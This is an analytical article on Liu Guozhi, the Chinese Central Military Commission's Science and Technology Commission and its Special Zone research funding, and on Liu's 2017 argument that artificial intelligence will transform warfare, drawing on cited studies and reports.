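# Liu Guozhi, the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, and AI in warfare

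## Liu Guozhi and the founding of the Science and Technology Commission

Liu Guozhi, born in Liaoning province in November 1960, is a Chinese microwave physicist and lieutenant general who rose through the country's nuclear test programme. From January 2016 to 2021 he was the first director of the Science and Technology Commission, the part of China's military high command responsible for defence science. The commission advises the leadership on new weapons technology and oversees the Special Zone, a channel for funding frontier research. In 2017, Liu argued publicly that artificial intelligence would transform war. The significance of that statement depends on what his office could do, and its documented powers are more modest than its title suggests.

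### The party's army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) comprises all of China's military services, including the navy and air force, and belongs to the Communist Party. Asia Society's *Military* (2024) calls it "a party army, not a national army". Xi Jinping commands it as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), a small committee whose other members are senior officers. The party and the state formally have separate CMCs, but both have the same members. Xi cut the membership from eleven to seven in 2017.

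The Ministry of National Defense has no operational authority, though a foreign reader might take it for the headquarters. It mainly handles military diplomacy and press briefings. The departments and commissions directly beneath the CMC do the staff work. The CMC almost never publicises its meetings, and outsiders know these bodies mostly from official announcements, white papers and the careers of the people in charge.

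### Liu's career

Liu earned a bachelor's degree in 1983, a master's in 1986 and a doctorate in 1992, all from Tsinghua University. He worked at the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology from 1986 to 2002 and became its director. He specialized in high-power microwaves, intense pulses of radiation that can disrupt or burn out electronic equipment. China Daily's short biography, *Liu Guozhi* (2022), credits him with pioneering the technology in China and lists seven national prizes, five of them for scientific and technological progress. Cheung (2019), in *Keeping Up with the Jundui*, also lists accelerator physics among his areas of expertise. The two fields are related because many high-power microwave sources draw their energy from beams of fast electrons.

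He moved from research into command, becoming deputy commander and then commander of the China Nuclear Test Base. In 2009 the Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him an academician, the country's highest scholarly title. (Caixin's *Ex-Directors of China’s Military Tech Commission Lose Elite Academic Titles* (2026) reported that two successive heads of the Science and Technology Commission had lost their places in the academies without an official announcement.) In December 2010 he became a deputy head of the General Armament Department, which had handled the PLA's weapons development and procurement since 1998.

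In 2014 Liu succeeded Li Andong as head of that department's science and technology committee. Accounts of his life differ on whether this happened in July or September. Caixin reported the appointment on 3 September, so he held the post by then, and September is the safer date.

Liu also had a political career usual for a senior officer. He was a delegate to three successive party congresses and a deputy in the national legislature, and in 2017 he joined the party's Central Committee, which has about two hundred full members. None of his posts was in computing. Any authority he had on artificial intelligence in 2017 came more from his office and the advice it received than from his own research. By 2022 he had returned to science as a research fellow at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, where he worked on terahertz biophysics and proposed hypotheses about the physics of biological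 neural networks.

### From the 1982 body to the commission

The office is much older than its present name. In July 1982 the CMC merged three organisations that had shared responsibility for defence science and the arms industry: its own science and equipment body, the PLA's defence science commission, and the defence industry office of the State Council, China's cabinet. The new Commission of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense answered to both the CMC and the State Council. Its early scientific leaders included Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's rocket programme, and Zhu Guangya, a nuclear physicist.

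The aim in those years was to catch up. In *Reforming Defense Science, Technology, and Industry*, Ding (1994) wrote as chairman of the 1982 body that the demands of a "high-tech regional war" obliged China to speed up weapons research and reach the advanced world level. Ding does not mention surpassing other countries in that passage.

In April 1998 the CMC set up the General Armament Department, which took over the 1982 body's technical leadership as its own science and technology committee. Zhu Guangya was the committee's first director. The department was one of four "general departments", all led by army officers, which together also served as the headquarters of the ground forces. Cheung judges that the department's bias towards the ground forces hampered its management of armaments as a whole. The department also stood between the CMC and the committee's scientists when they wanted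 to put a case to the CMC.

Xi's military reform removed the layer between Liu's committee and the CMC. A leading group under Xi's chairmanship began planning in March 2014, and by Cheung's account it held more than 800 forums and seminars involving 690 military units before approving a plan in July 2015. Xi announced the reorganisation on 31 December 2015. Mulvenon, in *China's "Goldwater-Nichols"?*, calls it the most sweeping since the 1950s. It abolished the four general departments and spread their work over fifteen organs directly under the CMC: seven departments, three commissions and five smaller offices. The defence ministry's spokesman, Wu Qian, presented the new organs on 11 January 2016. Liu's committee became one of the three commissions. Most of the rest of the General Armament Department became the Equipment Development Department, while responsibility for ground-force equipment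 went to a new army headquarters.

The reform had many purposes, chiefly joint command and party discipline, but one directly concerned research. For years China had improved its weapons by buying foreign technology, absorbing it and modifying it. According to Cheung, Xi believed that foreign countries had become much less willing to sell the most important technologies, so China would have to invent them. Cheung sees the elevation of Liu's committee as a sign that the leadership, and Xi in particular, was serious about doing so.

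### What the move changed

Much stayed the same when the committee became a commission. The Chinese word *weiyuanhui* covers both terms, so the name hardly changed in Chinese. Liu stayed on as director. *Central Military Commission Reforms* (Saunders, Ding and colleagues, 2019) describes the commission as continuing its old work of advising the PLA's leaders on weapons development and bringing the armed forces together with the defence industry.

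The main change was that Liu now reported to the CMC itself rather than to the head of an armaments department. The Diplomat's *The PLA's New Push for Military Technology Innovation* (2020) describes the result as a "much more prominent and direct role" in guiding the leadership. That is plausible, but the leadership may not have time to respond quickly. Saunders and colleagues point out that the reform left Xi with a larger and more complicated staff to supervise, under a system that reserves all important military decisions for him, and they ask how much time he can give to it.

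The move did not bring Liu a higher grade either. Every PLA post carries a grade, distinct from the officer's rank, and grades determine which organisations are senior to others. Mulvenon publishes a table, compiled by the PLA specialist Ken Allen, that puts the commission at theatre deputy leader grade, the new name for the grade Liu already held in the General Armament Department. This placement is an inference, because the table assumes that each new organ has the grade its leader held before. On the same reasoning, the Equipment Development Department stood well above the commission, at the grade of a CMC member, since its first head, General Zhang Youxia, had been a CMC member as head of the old department. The seven-member CMC of 2017 no longer reserved a seat for the head of the Equipment Development Department, and the commission's director never had a reserved seat.

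The commission has three bureaus: a general office for administration, a bureau for science and technology strategy, and a bureau for innovation. Their names broadly match the commission's stated duties.

### Military-civil fusion

According to Xinhua's *The Ministry of National Defense press conference on Central Military Commission restructuring* (2016), Wu Qian named three tasks for the commission: strategic management of defence science, independent innovation, and coordination between civilian and military technology. The third is part of military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and talent.

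Chinese governments had promoted "civil-military integration" since the early 2000s, before Xi took power, but in Cheung's judgement they had achieved little. The top decision-making bodies coordinated poorly, intellectual property had weak protection, and the civilian and military sectors lacked common technical standards. Xi renamed the policy and in 2015 made it a national strategy. A central body chaired by Xi took charge of it in January 2017. The policy extends well beyond laboratories, and The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* counts logistics, personnel and wartime mobilization as part of it.

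The PLA had traditionally relied on a closed circle of state-owned arms companies, but much of the new technology was emerging elsewhere. Yatsuzuka (2021), in *China’s Way for an Innovation-Driven PLA*, notes that private money paid for a little under 80 per cent of China's research and development, and that the telecommunications company Huawei alone spent about 2.4 trillion yen on it in 2019. In 2015 and 2017 the government simplified the four permits that a private company needed to do military work. Beijing also had a competitive motive. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, told a US congressional panel that Beijing meant to catch up with and then surpass the United States, and that it had concentrated on emerging technologies in which the American lead was not secure.

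In 2017 the commission and the civilian Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued a five-year plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology. The plan provided for an integrated system of basic and frontier research in eight fields, including artificial intelligence, quantum technology, biotechnology and new materials. It is among the firmest evidence about Liu's office because it shows that the commission set priorities for research beyond the PLA.

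Fusion has since lost some of its standing as a slogan. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) describes "national strategic integration" as a broader approach that has replaced it, and notes that the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023. Despite its similar name, that commission is separate from Liu's old office and belongs to the party's system for directing science as a whole.

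### The director's powers

China's government set out the commission's duties most fully in its defence white paper of July 2019. As Yatsuzuka summarises them, the commission administers defence science and technology strategy, leads frontier innovation in an organised way, and promotes military-civil fusion in science and technology. All three duties concern direction, and the list does not include buying weapons or running laboratories.

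Wu Qian said the Equipment Development Department was responsible for military equipment planning, research and development, and procurement management, under what he called a centralized model. If Liu wanted the PLA to adopt a new kind of drone, he could recommend it and perhaps support the early research, but the documented authority to develop and procure it lay with that department and the services. The division between the department and the commission was not always clear. In 2020 the department opened a "Rapid Support" page on its procurement website where outsiders could submit research proposals, at about the time the commission was inviting unconventional ideas from civilians. The Diplomat sees some coordination in the timing but says any direct link is unclear. The timing would also be consistent with the two offices competing for the same inventors.

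Most of the laboratories were elsewhere too. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's leading research institution, and Xi reorganised it in 2017 to bring military theory and technology together. Asia Society puts it at deputy theatre level, so its president was Liu's equal in grade if Allen's table is right. Another CMC organ, the Military Science Research Steering Committee, also new in 2017, directs research at the academy and at the PLA's two main universities.

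Yatsuzuka tentatively suggests that the two CMC research organs divide their work, with the commission handling applied work on equipment and the steering committee handling basic and theoretical work. This fits poorly with the 2017 fusion plan, in which the commission endorsed a system for basic research. Comparisons with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, also do little to clarify the two bodies' roles. The Diplomat compares the commission with DARPA and finds that it lacks the agency's vision and research prowess. Yatsuzuka cites reports that the steering committee was the body modelled on DARPA, but says only that the committee may have the power to finance projects.

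On 12 September 2020, with Liu still in charge, the commission held its first open house day for defence innovation in Beijing. It had accepted 755 ideas from the public beforehand, online and by post. The commission's leaders met 44 representatives of universities, research institutes and companies, and told its relevant offices to follow up. The organisers wanted younger researchers and firms from outside the traditional arms industry, and they planned to repeat the event every month.

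The record shows that Liu, as director, could advise the CMC, help write national research plans, solicit ideas and assign his own staff to work on them. The commission's grade, its share of applied research and how closely it worked with the Equipment Development Department are all inferences, and so, in part, is its control of money. The Diplomat says only that the Special Zone "appears to be" a funding programme under the commission's innovation bureau. If so, the programme was the closest thing Liu had to a budget he could spend at his own discretion.

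## The Special Zone and how it funds defence research

The National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone, or Special Zone, is a funding channel rather than a physical place. The Chinese word for "special zone", *tequ*, is also used for the special economic zones, such as Shenzhen, where Beijing loosened its ordinary economic rules from 1980. The name implies similar latitude for research, but it is harder to establish how much the zone has, because outsiders see the commission's funding mainly through contest notices and the calls that universities pass on to their staff.

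### Origins

The zone was operating by December 2019, though it may be much older. That month, its "expert group" helped run a contest in recognising ground targets. *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics* (De La Bruyère, 2021) lists the group as an organiser of that contest and of three more in January 2020.

The Special Zone's policy background is clearer. The 2017 five-year plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology, *“十三五”科技军民融合发展专项规划*, said that military and civilian research lacked overall design, that incentives to share results were weak and that the channels between them worked badly. It called for a special fund for basic research with defence uses, experiments in how to manage research, and faster conversion of frontier technology into combat power. The zone fits that description well, but the plan does not name it, so the plan cannot be used as evidence of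 its legal basis or founding date.

Far more detail is available on a sister scheme, the National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Rapid Response Teams. The commission set up the first team in Shenzhen in 2018, and teams in Chongqing and Dalian followed. The teams were meant to find commercial products with military uses. They made monthly field visits, asked companies for quick solutions to military problems, and staged demonstrations where officers could meet inventors and investors. The zone's expert group partnered with them in four of the six contests that De La Bruyère found. The teams are therefore good evidence of how the commission worked with outsiders, but less so of the zone's internal rules.

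### From topic to weapon

The choice of topic, the first step in a project, is one of the hardest to observe. China's long-term plans for weapons development are secret, as Cheung (2023) told a US congressional commission, and are only occasionally mentioned in public. An outsider can read a request for a better underwater sensor without learning which service wanted it or what it was meant to replace. Some topics may have come from the Rapid Response Teams, which were also supposed to bring back ideas from their visits to companies.

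The teams then publish their requests. The Shenzhen team's first batch, on 11 April 2018, contained seven, including one for software to recognise targets at sea from video, due in twelve months. De La Bruyère counts 57 requests up to the end of April 2020, 37 of them from the last four months. Either the teams had become much busier or their later notices were easier to find. Most stated deadlines were six to twelve months, but during the first weeks of the COVID-19 epidemic the teams asked for an emergency drone in five days and reusable protective clothing in twenty.

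Universities received a different kind of call. Nanchang Hangkong University's *各类科技项目信息指南* (2022), a guide to research grants for its staff, describes a "173 Plan" fund for new principles, concepts and methods. It puts the fund under the same heading as the commission's Rapid Response Team, although basic research and quick commercial solutions are rather different things to ask for. The round it describes had three lists of topics:

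| List | Research topics |
|---|---|
| Open | 19 |
| Class A | 295 |
| Class B | 89 |

The label on the first list implies that classes A and B were restricted. If so, the public could see fewer than 5 per cent of the topics. The fields included military AI.

The 173 fund mainly supported projects led by researchers under 45. The Rapid Response Teams sought companies, and some of their notices gave priority to Chinese materials and equipment. But private firms had reasons to hesitate. Besides the weak protection of intellectual property, Yatsuzuka points to the burden of information security and notes that a fusion law first proposed in 2012 had still not passed in 2021.

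Neighbouring programmes had more explicit rules. SASTIND's *国防科技工业强基工程基础研究与前沿技术项目指南* (2018), a call for proposals from the civilian agency that supervises the arms industry, required private firms to apply through their local defence-industry office and limited applicants to one channel per project to avoid duplication. Evidently, officials knew that several bodies were funding similar work.

The organisers' judging methods are clearest in the contests. In the ground-target contest of December 2019, they compared algorithms on video from real settings. For a communications contest announced in January 2020, teams spread their equipment through buildings, city blocks and underground passages, and the organisers scored them on video and voice transmission and on average delay. These tests are fair and reasonably objective. For the ordinary requests, De La Bruyère does not describe who read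 the proposals or how they chose among them.

The last step was to transfer a result to the Equipment Development Department and the services, which handled procurement. Other programmes prepared for this step in advance. For example, one entry in *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, a list of early-stage equipment projects, offered up to 2 million yuan over 24 months for an eye-tracking system that a soldier could use to give commands. The winner had to deliver a prototype with at least 90 per cent accuracy and then join an integration test led by the contractor on a related project. De La Bruyère's list of the commission's 57 requests gives no outcomes, so it doesn't show how many led to equipment in service.

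### The "Ground Sentinel" contest

The Rapid Response Team announced an AI contest, "Ground Sentinel", on 6 January 2020, co-organised with the zone's expert group. The topic was city-centre security. Entrants had to analyse images and video taken under ordinary surveillance conditions, and the tasks included recognising faces, suspicious objects and dangerous behaviour. The stated purpose was to select new technical solutions and encourage the "smart security" industry.

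Applicants who had already supported the security systems of national ministries or provinces received priority. This preference was a sensible way to get a working product, but it made newcomers less likely to win, even though finding them was supposed to be one of the attractions of holding contests.

De La Bruyère gives no prize money, contract value or winner, and does not report whether any entry was put to use. She concludes from the contest that military-civil fusion produces tools for civilian settings as well as turning civilian technology into weapons. The evidence supports her. The notice described a city rather than a battlefield, and a system that picks out a threatening person in a crowd is of at least as much interest to the police as to an army.

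AI in the narrower sense of advanced software was not a large part of the teams' published work. Of the 63 requests and contests, 17 concerned autonomy or guidance, 17 sensors or networks, and 14 manufacturing. De La Bruyère suggests that advanced algorithms were scarce because of stricter secrecy, development times too long for a rapid scheme, or lower priority. The 173 fund lends some support to the first two reasons, since it had a military AI field, allowed projects up to three years and apparently kept most of its topics off the open list.

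### Money and recent activity

The most reliable figures are for the 173 fund. Nanchang Hangkong University lists grants of 2 to 3 million yuan for a key project and less than 1 million for a general one. Three million yuan was then about 450,000 US dollars, enough for a small research group but not for building a weapon. If each of the 403 topics had supported one project at the top rate, the round would have cost about 1.2 billion yuan. This only illustrates the scale, because a topic might have supported several projects or none, and most projects may have been general ones.

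There is no comparable basis for estimating the zone's total budget. De La Bruyère calls the Rapid Response Teams a relatively small programme by funding, staff and number of projects. Kim (2026), in *Science and Technology Commission of the CMC*, finds that primary sources on the commission's budget, personnel and projects "remain thin". Any confident total for the zone should therefore include a thorough explanation of how it was derived.

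It is also unclear whether the zone still issues projects. The latest dated request that De La Bruyère cites is from April 2020. The university guide, from May 2022, describes the Rapid Response Team as open to applications all year, which suggests that the commission's wider system outlasted Liu's directorship. In July 2026, Kim still described the commission as leading research on emerging technology, but this does not show that the zone itself issued any calls in 2025 or 2026.

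### Other military contests

Other military bodies also ran contests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 18 nationwide technology challenges whose hosts included the CMC's training department, the PLA's logistics force and the National University of Defense Technology. More than half concerned drones or defences against them.

Some rival contests were much closer to combat than "Ground Sentinel". The Diplomat's *The PLA’s AI Competitions* (2020) describes one hosted by the Equipment Development Department, in which entrants trained AI to plan a joint attack on an island held by an adversary. Each side had nearly a hundred simulated units, and the attacker aimed to paralyse the defence by striking two command posts. The Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, ran an image recognition contest supported by an institute that works on missile guidance.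 In the air force's drone-swarm contest, winning technologies reportedly received priority in the service's early equipment research. This gave entrants a route towards adoption, and De La Bruyère describes no equivalent in the commission's contests.

The army's use of contests predates the commission in its present form. The Diplomat traces it to a competition for unmanned vehicles that the General Armament Department held in 2014. Liu was a senior figure in that department at the time, but the account credits the department's army equipment office and does not mention him.

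### The comparison with DARPA

Writers often call the commission China's DARPA. Kim reports the comparison and rejects it as an equivalence, and the details mostly bear Kim out.

DARPA is separate from the American armed services so that it can pursue ideas they have not asked for, and the commission has similar independence because it sits directly under the CMC. But Congress funds DARPA through a published budget, while the commission's control over its own money is much less certain.

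The greater difference from DARPA is in the role of programme managers. DARPA hires technical specialists for a few years, and each of them proposes a programme, chooses the contractors and can stop paying them. The zone has an expert group that helps to organise a contest, which is a smaller role than controlling a budget. Yatsuzuka notes that the commission advertised for civilian researchers in 2021. This brought in outside talent, but it does not show that the recruits could run their own programmes. Yatsuzuka also finds it unclear whether people move between the other CMC research body, the Military Science Research Steering Committee, and private industry as freely as they do at DARPA.

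Tolerance of failure is hard to judge without a list of failures. A request for a specified component within twelve months leaves little room for an idea that might not work. The 173 fund, which supports work on new principles for up to three years, comes closer to the kind of risk DARPA takes. So does the Rapid Response Team's project to develop exoskeletons, wearable frames that add to a soldier's strength, which the team planned in stages from December 2018 to December 2021. A more important question is whether a researcher who tried something bold and failed could expect another grant.

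The Special Zone and DARPA differ less in secrecy than one might expect. DARPA also runs classified programmes, and Yatsuzuka observes that military-civil fusion has obliged the PLA to publish more about its needs, since companies cannot respond to calls they have not seen. Even so, only 19 of the 403 topics are open.

There is also some doubt that Chinese planners wanted to copy DARPA. Yatsuzuka cites a 2018 book by Yu Chuanxin, of the Academy of Military Sciences, and a co-author. They wanted to learn from DARPA but concluded that China need not imitate it exactly, because they thought it met the services' needs poorly, had trouble transferring technology and lacked a comprehensive system. De La Bruyère suggests that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military use, is a better American parallel for the Rapid Response Teams. That comparison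 fits the teams' short deadlines and visits to companies, but the 173 fund looks more like an ordinary research grant with a military sponsor.

### Liu's part

Liu was director when the commission founded the Rapid Response Teams and when the zone's experts helped to run their contests, so he can reasonably receive some credit as head of the organisation. There is little evidence that he was more personally involved, for example by choosing topics, awarding grants or setting rules. De La Bruyère attributes the teams to the commission and never mentions Liu, and Nanchang Hangkong University's entry on the 173 fund names only the commission.

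The policy of opening defence research to outsiders also had sponsors more powerful than Liu. The South China Morning Post's *China’s military recruits private experts to work on defence technology projects* reports that Xu Qiliang and Zhang Youxia, the two vice-chairmen of the CMC, publicly called for closer work with private companies. Fusion was also Xi's own policy. Liu may have designed the zone, argued for it, or merely signed papers that others had prepared. His views on AI are much better documented because he stated them in public.

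## Liu's 2017 argument that AI will transform war

Liu publicly made his case for military AI at least twice in 2017, in March and October. The two statements overlap, but English translations make it hard to tell how much.

### Two statements

On 7 March 2017, during the annual session of the national legislature, China Military Online published an interview with Liu, who was a deputy there. Liu said the world was "on the eve of a new scientific and technological revolution" and "entering the era of intelligentization". He expected AI to fundamentally change military units' "programming" (presumably their composition), operating style, equipment and methods of generating combat power, leading to a profound military revolution. He warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) gives the fullest English account of the interview.

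CCTV News carried the other statement on 22 October. According to its headline, Liu called military intelligentization "a strategic opportunity for our military to turn sharply to surpass". This statement was separate from the remarks about a military revolution, which Kania had already quoted in June in an article for The Strategy Bridge.

"Turn sharply to surpass" translates *wandao chaoche*, or overtaking on the curve, a Chinese racing metaphor for passing a leader at a moment of change. Liu had used the same phrase in March, but Kania translated it as seizing "the opportunity to change paradigms", which dropped the racing image. Bresnick (2024), in the CSET study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, quotes Liu as calling intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors on the curve. That wording is closer to the October headline than to the March interview.

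### How far the argument was Liu's own

The October statement is weak evidence that Liu had reached his view independently. Xi had opened the Communist Party's congress with a report on 18 October. *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, from Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research (2024), quotes the report's instruction to speed up the development of military intelligentization. Liu was a delegate, and the congress was still sitting when CCTV ran its item. Other officers were praising the report in the same days. Xinhua quoted the political commissar of the National Defense University and the deputy captain of the destroyer Zhengzhou, who admired the leadership's strategic vision. Liu may have believed what he said when he repeated Xi's instruction four days after the report, but he would probably have said much the same if he had not.

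The March interview is better evidence because it came seven months before Xi's call, but most of its ideas were already in circulation. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the National Defense University, had written about this kind of warfare since the early 2000s, and in January 2016 the PLA's newspaper published his article on the dawn of an "intelligentization military revolution". That spring, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go, and PLA thinkers held a workshop on what the match meant for military command. In June 2016 the same newspaper discussed how defence science could overtake rivals during a period of change. Kania described the PLA's interest in "intelligentized" warfare to a US congressional commission in *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), twelve days before Liu's interview appeared.

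Xi had also been talking about a global military revolution since at least August 2014. Beijing Review's *Xi Underlines Innovation in Military Upgrading* (2017) reports that on 12 March, five days after the interview, Xi told the PLA's lawmakers that scientific and technological innovation was the key to improving the armed forces. Liu's commission existed to advise the leadership on such matters and may have contributed to the congress report, but the order of dates does not prove that it did.

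Liu's remarks were not official doctrine. In April 2020, Brookings noted that the CMC had yet to release a formal strategy for military AI, and four years later Bresnick found that the PLA had still not published guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. The interview is best read as a senior officer's endorsement, blunter than most, of a view that PLA theorists had developed.

### Mechanization, informatization and intelligentization

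Chinese military writing divides modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization equips a force with machines such as tanks, warships and aircraft. Informatization connects these machines, and Bresnick describes the PLA as using information technology to improve command, guide precision strikes and exploit space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligentization adds AI, which takes over some of the work of interpreting information and deciding what to do with it.

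In a tank, for example, the engine and gun belong to mechanization, and a data link that shows the crew what a distant drone can see belongs to informatization. A program that finds the enemy vehicle in the drone's video and recommends which tank should fire belongs to intelligentization. Brookings points out that a weapon can be unmanned, and even partly automatic, and still have little autonomy or "intelligence" of its own, so removing the crew does not by itself amount to intelligentization.

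The boundary between intelligentization and informatization is blurred, and Bresnick thinks the official definitions are deliberately vague. Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of informatization in the PLA's General Staff Department, wrote in 2015 of an "information revolution" that moved from digitalization through networking to intelligentization. On that account, AI completes informatization. Hsieh (2020), in a Taiwanese air force journal, reports that the PLA regards intelligentized war as a fifth generation of warfare, after those of cold weapons, firearms, mechanization and informatization. Liu's talk of a new era fits the second account better. This matters to his argument because a new era would offer a better chance to overtake rivals than the last stage of the old one.

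Taken together, Liu's remarks amount to the following argument:

1. AI changes how wars are fought and won. (Liu says this in March.)
2. Such a change reduces the advantage that the leading military has built up. (Liu leaves this unstated, and the image of the curve implies it.)
3. China is in a position to exploit the change. (Liu mostly leaves this unstated too.)
4. So the PLA has a rare chance to overtake. (Liu uses the image of overtaking in both statements.)

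### AI and the conduct of war

The usual argument that AI will revolutionize war is about speed. PLA theorists often borrow a model from the American colonel John Boyd, in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, then begins again. If software sorts reports and proposes a plan in seconds, the side using it can act again before the enemy has responded to its first move. In 2016, Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College extended this argument to predict a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human thought can no longer keep up with the fighting. Liu's claim that AI will fundamentally change war doesn't depend on anything so extreme.

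In *The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance*, the Chinese international relations scholars Jia and Wang (2020) agree with most of Liu's account of how AI affects war, but not with his conclusion that AI will transform it. They analyse a fighting force by its units, structure and processes. They argue that AI makes units more capable and unmanned units cheaper, which makes it practical to spread a force across a decentralised network that is harder to destroy. AI also speeds up Boyd's cycle. But they describe the result as informatized war with intelligent units, an improved version of the existing form of war. They also expect AI to strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence without disturbing nuclear deterrence, and so help preserve the balance between those powers.

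Much of this disagreement is about labels. Cheap unmanned units, decentralised networks and faster decisions cover most of the changes on Liu's list, whether or not they amount to a "revolution". Jia and Wang also treat AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules, which describes the systems of 2020 better than those of 2026. Their point about the balance of power is harder to answer. Nuclear weapons would still deter attack even if one side had better software, so a revolution in conventional fighting might change the relative position of China and the United States much less than Liu's image suggests.

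Recent combat supports the claim about speed. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials cited in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

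### Why a leader might lose its lead

Maven is also a problem for Liu's argument, because the military that used it on this scale was the one the PLA hoped to overtake. The racing image assumes that a faster car helps the leader less on a bend, where skill and nerve count for more than engine power. The military equivalent would be a change that made existing aircraft carriers, bases and experience less valuable, so that a newcomer no longer had to match them.

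The PLA had good reason to hope for such a change. Kania writes that it failed to keep pace with the information revolution and feared another "generational gap" with the US military. Xi's 2017 report called for the PLA to achieve basic mechanization and make major progress in informatization by 2020. Because it was still completing these two stages, the PLA stood to gain from a third that reset the competition.

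AI could make an American strength less valuable. Kania suggests that the PLA might send swarms of drones to saturate the defences of US aircraft carriers. If that worked, China could make a very expensive fleet less effective without building an equal one. This is the best reply to the objection that the United States is too far ahead for any newcomer to catch up, although Kania presents it as a possible use, not a tested capability.

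However, AI depends heavily on what the earlier stages produce. Wang Huaimin (2024), of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, writes in *Intrinsic Logic of Integrated Development of Mechanization, Informatization, and Intelligentization* that the mechanized age produced the computer and the information age produced AI. Each technology then broke through the limits of the age that had produced it, so Wang sees both continuity and disruption. The continuity favours the leader, because a force with better sensors, better data links and more records of real operations has more data for its software. Official policy has moved in the same direction, and under China's five-year plan for 2021–2025 the PLA was to develop all three stages together. That is sensible, but it resembles steady catching up more than sudden overtaking.

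The information revolution is a poor precedent for Liu, because recognising the change early did not put the Soviet Union ahead. Soviet theorists were the first to see how information technology would transform war, as Kania notes, but the United States had the advantage in the technology. Kania argues that China, unlike the Soviet Union, has the technological prerequisites. But the United States had also recognised AI's military potential, and the PLA drew much of its early thinking about AI from the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy to regain a clear military lead through AI and robotics.

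Huang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations in the Next Decade*, predicted that AI would set off a new arms race but could not, for the time being, fundamentally change the balance of military power. This is compatible with Liu's view that AI will transform fighting, because war can change a great deal without shifting the balance of power if every major military adopts AI at a similar pace.

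### China's position

Liu's comments on military-civil fusion come closest to explaining why China in particular should benefit. Kania cites the March interview for the slogan "shared construction, shared enjoyment, and shared use", meaning that the armed forces and civilian industry should build and use technology together. She makes most of the remaining case herself. In July 2017 the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese teams dominated ImageNet, a leading computer vision contest, in 2016 and 2017. China was also on course to hold 30 per cent of the world's data by 2030.

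Some of these advantages looked weaker even at the time. Kania cites LinkedIn figures for early 2017 that show 850,000 filled AI positions in the United States and 50,000 in China, although such figures probably favour the country with more LinkedIn users. Civilian data also has limited military use, since even millions of photographs of shoppers do little to help a program recognise a submarine. Kania warned that the PLA might struggle to collect and share data on its own forces and those of its opponents. By 2018 a Chinese assessment had found that the PLA had too few AI tools to process the information its reconnaissance systems were already gathering.

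Bresnick's study is the most systematic account of such doubts. He read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, researchers in the defence industry 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA 12. He recorded the concerns and recommendations in each article. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, he treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA lacked it.

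The later experts broadly agreed with Liu that AI gave China a unique opportunity to catch up with the United States or surpass it. Many also thought the PLA was behind. They worried about how it collected, managed and analysed data, about its high-end sensors, and about whether its communications would survive intense fighting. They also found its testing of new systems inadequate, along with its military standards, which Liu had already said should be unified.

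Bresnick acknowledges that his method has limits. A recommendation to build better sensors may show ambition more than weakness, since every military wants better sensors. Some authors had no access to secret programmes, and censorship may have removed the harshest judgments. He selected the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common pessimism is among Chinese experts generally. They also stop at the end of 2022, before four years of rapid progress in AI. They do show both confidence in the opportunity and doubt about the PLA's readiness, often from the same people.

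The PLA has bought AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, predictive maintenance, navigation and target recognition, according to earlier CSET research that Bresnick summarises. This fairly wide range of purchases suggests that intelligentization is more than a slogan. Judging how well the systems work would require evidence from realistic exercises or combat, because contracts show only what the PLA wanted. Hsieh judged in 2020 that the PLA was still at an early stage of observation and experiment.

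The Taiwanese institute's December 2024 study found that China could not catch up with the United States in military AI in the short term, partly because of American restrictions on technology. But it also found that the PLA could compensate by concentrating on particular areas of operations or by devising new tactics for its existing equipment. The second finding may matter more for Taiwan, because China could become more dangerous in the Taiwan Strait without leading the world in AI.

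Computing power is one of the clearest measures of the remaining gap. In "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that this site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The shortage matters less for some weapons, because a program that recognises ships from a drone needs only a tiny fraction of such a site's capacity. It is more serious for training large general-purpose models, which might one day help a headquarters plan a campaign.

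Recent Chinese statements still describe the opportunity as lying ahead. In September 2025, at a security forum in Beijing, experts told Global Times that the PLA must adapt to the military transformation and actively lead the development of military AI. Sun (2026), in an article on AI as a tool for strengthening the armed forces, again presents AI as the technology leading a new scientific and industrial revolution. Nine years after Liu's interview, leadership remained a goal. Outside China, Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, put the sceptical question directly in the title of an article, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*

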